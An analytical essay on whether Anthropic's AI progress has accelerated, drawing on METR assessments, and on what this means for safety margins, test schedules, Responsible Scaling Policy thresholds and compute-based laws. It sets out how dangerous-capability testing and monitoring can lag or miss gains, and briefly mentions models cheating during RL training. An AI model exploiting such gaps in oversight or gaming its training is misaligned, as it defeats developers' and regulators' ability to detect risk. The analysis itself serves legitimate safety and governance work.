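OpenAI's scores are consistent with nostalgebraist's reading. OpenAI has gained about 17 AECI points a year since April 2025, which is much closer to the trend since 2024 than to Anthropic's 29. OpenAI also uses AI in its research, so if AI assistance had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, one might expect a second acceleration at OpenAI. But an acceleration that began recently might not show up in an average over 19 months.

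METR's evidence on compute counts against the simplest version of this reading, in which Anthropic just used much more compute for training. But total compute could have grown at its old rate while Anthropic moved a larger share of it to RL, or got more from each RL run by building better tasks. The public cannot check for a shift toward RL, though METR could have, because Anthropic gave it compute data for each kind of training.

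Training aimed at benchmarks could have a similar effect, since developers can train for the tasks that make up AECI. In Epoch AI's study of the 2024 break, the only measure that showed no acceleration came from restricted programming tasks that recent RL had not focused on. A comparable test for Anthropic's models since October 2025 would help show how general the latest gains are.

The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based only on AI. METR dates the change in slope to October 2025, when it says other factors were probably important. AI assistance takes time to have an effect, because researchers have to adopt a new model, use it to find improvements and then train another one. So the early part of the faster trend probably had a different cause, and AI could explain the rest only if it took over as that cause weakened. This is possible, but a steady trend at the new slope does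 not show whether it happened.

### Do the redactions and company interests matter?

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its progress, since a reputation for rapid progress could attract investors. Tom's Hardware noted that the company published its figures on AI's share of its work days after filing to go public, and that nobody had audited them. The redactions prevent outsiders from testing whether such a reputation is deserved. During METR's assessment, and before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

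Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. That is a plausible reason for secrecy, since a method that doubled the pace of progress would be very valuable to a competitor. The same reason applies most strongly to the evidence that would be most useful to readers.

There is little sign that Anthropic pushed METR towards a higher figure. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, although it called a higher figure plausible in a private version of the same document. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The redactions are therefore a better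 reason to be unsure of METR's conclusion than to think it too high.

Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, forecasting a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's published estimates rose to at least 1.5 and then to about 1.7 before METR's figure of 1.9, partly because the data came to include newer models.

### A jump, a bend or a temporary burst?

The public record supports a lasting increase in Anthropic's rate of progress more clearly than a one-time jump. The scores of public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, which belongs to a family of larger models than the earlier Opus models, with the same rate of progress before and after. According to Mowshowitz, the scores of unreleased models rule this out because they continue to rise faster after the jump. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as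 before also fits well. If that is what happened, the lasting change is smaller than METR's main estimate, and part of the gain came from training a bigger model.

The evidence for a bend in late 2025 is weaker for the industry than for OpenAI, since METR's estimate including all developers is 1.4 times and OpenAI's capability scores show no break to match the one in its loss. The bend in OpenAI's loss is large, but it could easily be a temporary burst if the company was catching up after two years without larger pretraining runs.

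Nobody can yet tell whether Anthropic's faster pace is permanent. The table shows how many AECI points its best model would gain if progress immediately returned to the old pace, stayed at 29 points a year, or sped up steadily to twice that rate over a year.

| Time from now | Old pace returns | Current pace continues | Pace doubles over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.8 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
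| 6 months | 7.5 | 14.5 | 17.3 |
| 12 months | 15.0 | 29.0 | 41.8 |

A return to the old pace could be visible within about six months, even if each score is off by several points. Compounding growth would take longer to distinguish from steady growth at the new pace, because the two differ by less than three points after six months.

More scores will not show what caused the change unless Anthropic also publishes how much compute it used for pretraining and for RL, and its estimates of algorithmic progress. If most of the gain came after Anthropic moved compute to RL, nostalgebraist's reading would become more likely. METR's reading would become more likely if algorithms improved faster while staff and experimental compute grew at their old rates. Comparing similar teams with and without the newest models could be a more direct test, if it measured improvements to a trained model instead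 of lines of code.

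## What can capability tests still warn of when the old trend may not hold?

Capability tests can still show whether a finished model has an ability that someone thought to test for. How much warning they give about the next model depends on how quickly models improve, and Anthropic's seem to be improving about twice as fast as before. If a company chose its test schedule and safety margin under the old trend, its models could therefore become dangerously capable before the next test.

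### How large does a safety margin need to be?

Companies test for dangerous abilities at intervals. If a model scores far enough below the level they consider dangerous, they carry on until the next test. That distance is the safety margin, and it has to cover everything that could change before the next result:

margin ≥ g · (T + d) + e

Here g is the growth in capability per year, T is the time between tests, d is the time needed to finish a test, and e is the error in the score.

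Suppose a company tests its models every six months, each round takes a month, and its scores on a capability index can be off by 3 points, which is about the uncertainty in Epoch AI's score for Claude Opus 4.5. The growth rates in the table roughly match those of the best models before reasoning models appeared, the best models after that, and Anthropic's models since October 2025.

| Growth per year | Gain between tests | Gain during testing | Margin needed |
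|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 4 points | 0.7 points | 7.7 points |
| 15 points | 7.5 points | 1.3 points | 11.8 points |
| 30 points | 15 points | 2.5 points | 20.5 points |

If the company kept the middle margin while its models improved at 30 points a year, the margin would run out after three and a half months. The pace can also change between tests. If it rose steadily from 15 to 30 points a year over six months, the models would gain about 11.3 points in that time, instead of the 7.5 they would gain at a constant 15 points a year.

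A margin of 20.5 points would cover all these cases, but if progress turned out to be slow, at 8 points a year, the company would have to introduce its strictest safeguards about two and a half years before it needed them.

The calculation is also valid only if the dangerous ability improves along with the index. RL can take a model from almost no success on a task to mastery within one training run, and no margin in index points reliably allows for a jump like that.

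### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic used to tie its tests to a measure that came from pretraining. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full set of tests if a model's effective compute had risen at least fourfold since the last tested model, or if six months of finetuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as extra operations, so it rises fourfold if a new pretrained model performs as well as the old recipe would with four times the compute, even if the training run was no larger. Anthropic used calendar time for finetuning because it had no good way to measure those gains.

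An earlier version of the policy also mentioned a sixfold buffer between a model that passed its tests and a dangerous one, which would have been enough to cover a fourfold interval between tests. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy changes that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. The entry dates from October 2024, a month after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In it, Anthropic calls the risk minimal while capabilities improve "more smoothly with scale", but adds that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

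The effective-compute trigger could miss a capability gain as large as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. That model scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Anthropic's index, even though the two had the same pretraining loss. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 index points, so a fourfold rise in effective compute would add about 9. The gain was therefore as large as the one the trigger was meant to catch. The six-month rule could still catch such a gain, but possibly months late.

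Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has no effective-compute trigger and instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. These rules are an improvement because they cover gains from any kind of training, but they depend on Anthropic's judgment of what is significant, and the 30 days begin only once it has made that judgment. A Risk Report may also describe the models as they were a month before publication, so the description could be seven months old just before the next report. At 30 points a year, Anthropic's best model would have gained 17.5 points in that time.

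Some tests have also become too easy to provide a safety margin. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company rule out dangerous levels of research automation by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out even the lower of its two levels was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

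### Laws based on training compute

Some laws that use compute thresholds have the same weakness as the effective-compute trigger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that regulators chose these thresholds because pretraining made progress easy to follow. Large training runs needed scarce chips and energy, so few companies could attempt them, and scaling laws gave a rough idea of what each run would produce. If progress comes from reasoning models instead, a model can become much more capable without crossing a threshold.

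The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10^26. The EU can also classify a model as risky based on tests or a decision by the European Commission. But Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the law's wording suggests, because it gives regulators a clear way to decide which models to look at.

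The Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, which could include RL. But counting RL would make little difference while it is a small share of the total. The compute a model uses while answering is even harder to fit into the Act's wording. Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss would also miss gains from RL and from compute used while answering, unless companies combined these limits with other measurements.

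Caputo wrote when pretraining seemed to be reaching its limits, but OpenAI's loss has since fallen quickly. Caputo's argument still holds, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. The US threshold would not have covered those models, some of which set records, though the EU's lower threshold may have. Caputo recommends more transparency and closer monitoring of data, inference compute and new algorithms. Algorithms will be the hardest to monitor because companies keep their best ones secret.

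### How good are forecasts of agents' abilities?

A company could choose its margin more confidently if it could forecast its next test results. Version 2.2 asked Anthropic's staff for informal forecasts of this kind. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six formal methods. Two went directly from training compute or release date to a benchmark score. The other four first estimated a model's general capability, z, and then converted it to a score:

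z = c·x + d

score = σ(k·z + f)

Here x is the release date or the logarithm of training compute, and z is either an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's scores on many benchmarks. The function σ is an S-shaped curve, and the other letters are fitted constants.

They tested each method on 38 existing models and six benchmarks by fitting it to earlier models and forecasting later ones. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of the time.

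| Starting point | Directly to score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods start from a model's release date, perhaps because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But they assume capability rises in a straight line over time, so their forecasts would be wrong if the slope changed. None of the six benchmarks tests agents, so the errors may be larger for the abilities that worry evaluators most.

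Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo to forecast scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair. They forecast that in January 2026 models in a simple set-up would score 54 percent and the best systems would score 87 percent. They warned that both figures might be too low because their method did not account for gains from longer reasoning.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems with the researchers' simple tools and 62.2 percent with the best public ones. Evaluators who test a model with poor tools can therefore underestimate it by far more than the typical forecasting error, and their margin has to cover both sources of error.

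Later results give only a partial check on such forecasts. Soon after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, put the best SWE-Bench score at about 75 percent. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had forecast 85 percent by the end of that month. Pimpale and colleagues' higher forecast was 12 points above the reported score but had five months left, so the score neither confirmed nor refuted it. Cotra made the opposite error in January 2026. Her forecast of the time horizon at the end of the year already looked too low by March. Underestimating progress is more dangerous for a company choosing a margin, because the company then thinks it has more time than it does.

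### A threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic's current policy also has a threshold for how fast capabilities improve. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect progress twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

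In the policy's example of doubling the rate of progress, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of progress would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. This is a reasonable way to look for runaway acceleration, but it means AI could take over most of the research without crossing the threshold.

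The threshold proved hard to apply in its first serious use. Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 Risk Report that it had not yet reached a doubling, but it was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

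The disagreement was narrow. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. Brinsa adds that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so a yes-or-no answer leaves out most of what the evidence shows.

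On 6 November, Cotra used METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's acceleration to argue that the company had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic announced in a financial filing that it had. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. If the July models had crossed the threshold, the decision came almost four months late. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's best model would have gained about nine points in that time.

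Benchmark results necessarily lag behind research, because the work behind a new model is finished before anyone can test it. Zinner reports that Anthropic, in its filing, described much of its evidence as coming from "lagging indicators" and admitted that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. Expectations can give earlier warning, but Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, so outsiders can't judge whether its expectations are sound.

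Anthropic has also changed how it defines the threshold, replacing simpler definitions with more detailed ones, as Mowshowitz points out in the review *Anthropic Risk Report*. The latest revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date covered by METR's conclusion about the models. Anthropic had a good reason to clarify an ambiguous rule, but a company that can revise a threshold as its models approach it can also weaken that threshold.

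### Which remedy addresses which failure?

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing during RL runs | An ability or behaviour appears partway through training | Abilities that nobody has a test for |
| Testing by calendar time | RL or better tools improve a model without more pretraining | Larger gains between tests when progress speeds up |
| Tracking acceleration | The company set its schedule and margin for a slower pace | Recent changes, and sudden gains in one ability |
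| Wider margins | Growth or measurement error is larger than expected | Abilities that jump without a matching rise in the index |

Testing on a fixed schedule works better when combined with tracking whether progress is accelerating. If a company wants its models to gain no more than 7.5 points between tests, it can wait about 11 months when they improve at 8 points a year, but only six months at 15 points a year and three months at 30. This would work like the old fourfold rule, but with a measure that includes the effects of RL. But thorough testing takes time. Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six in 2024 because frequent deadlines left its teams less time to run comprehensive tests and develop better methods.

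Testing during RL requires a different schedule, based on training steps. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar idea for pretraining. If Anthropic lacked the security an existing model required, it would monitor new models during pretraining and pause if one became as capable as the existing one. For RL, evaluators would have to test intermediate versions of the model, since pretraining loss doesn't show what RL has added. A few quick tests every ten steps could catch a sudden rise in cheating that a thorough test at the end of the run would find too late.
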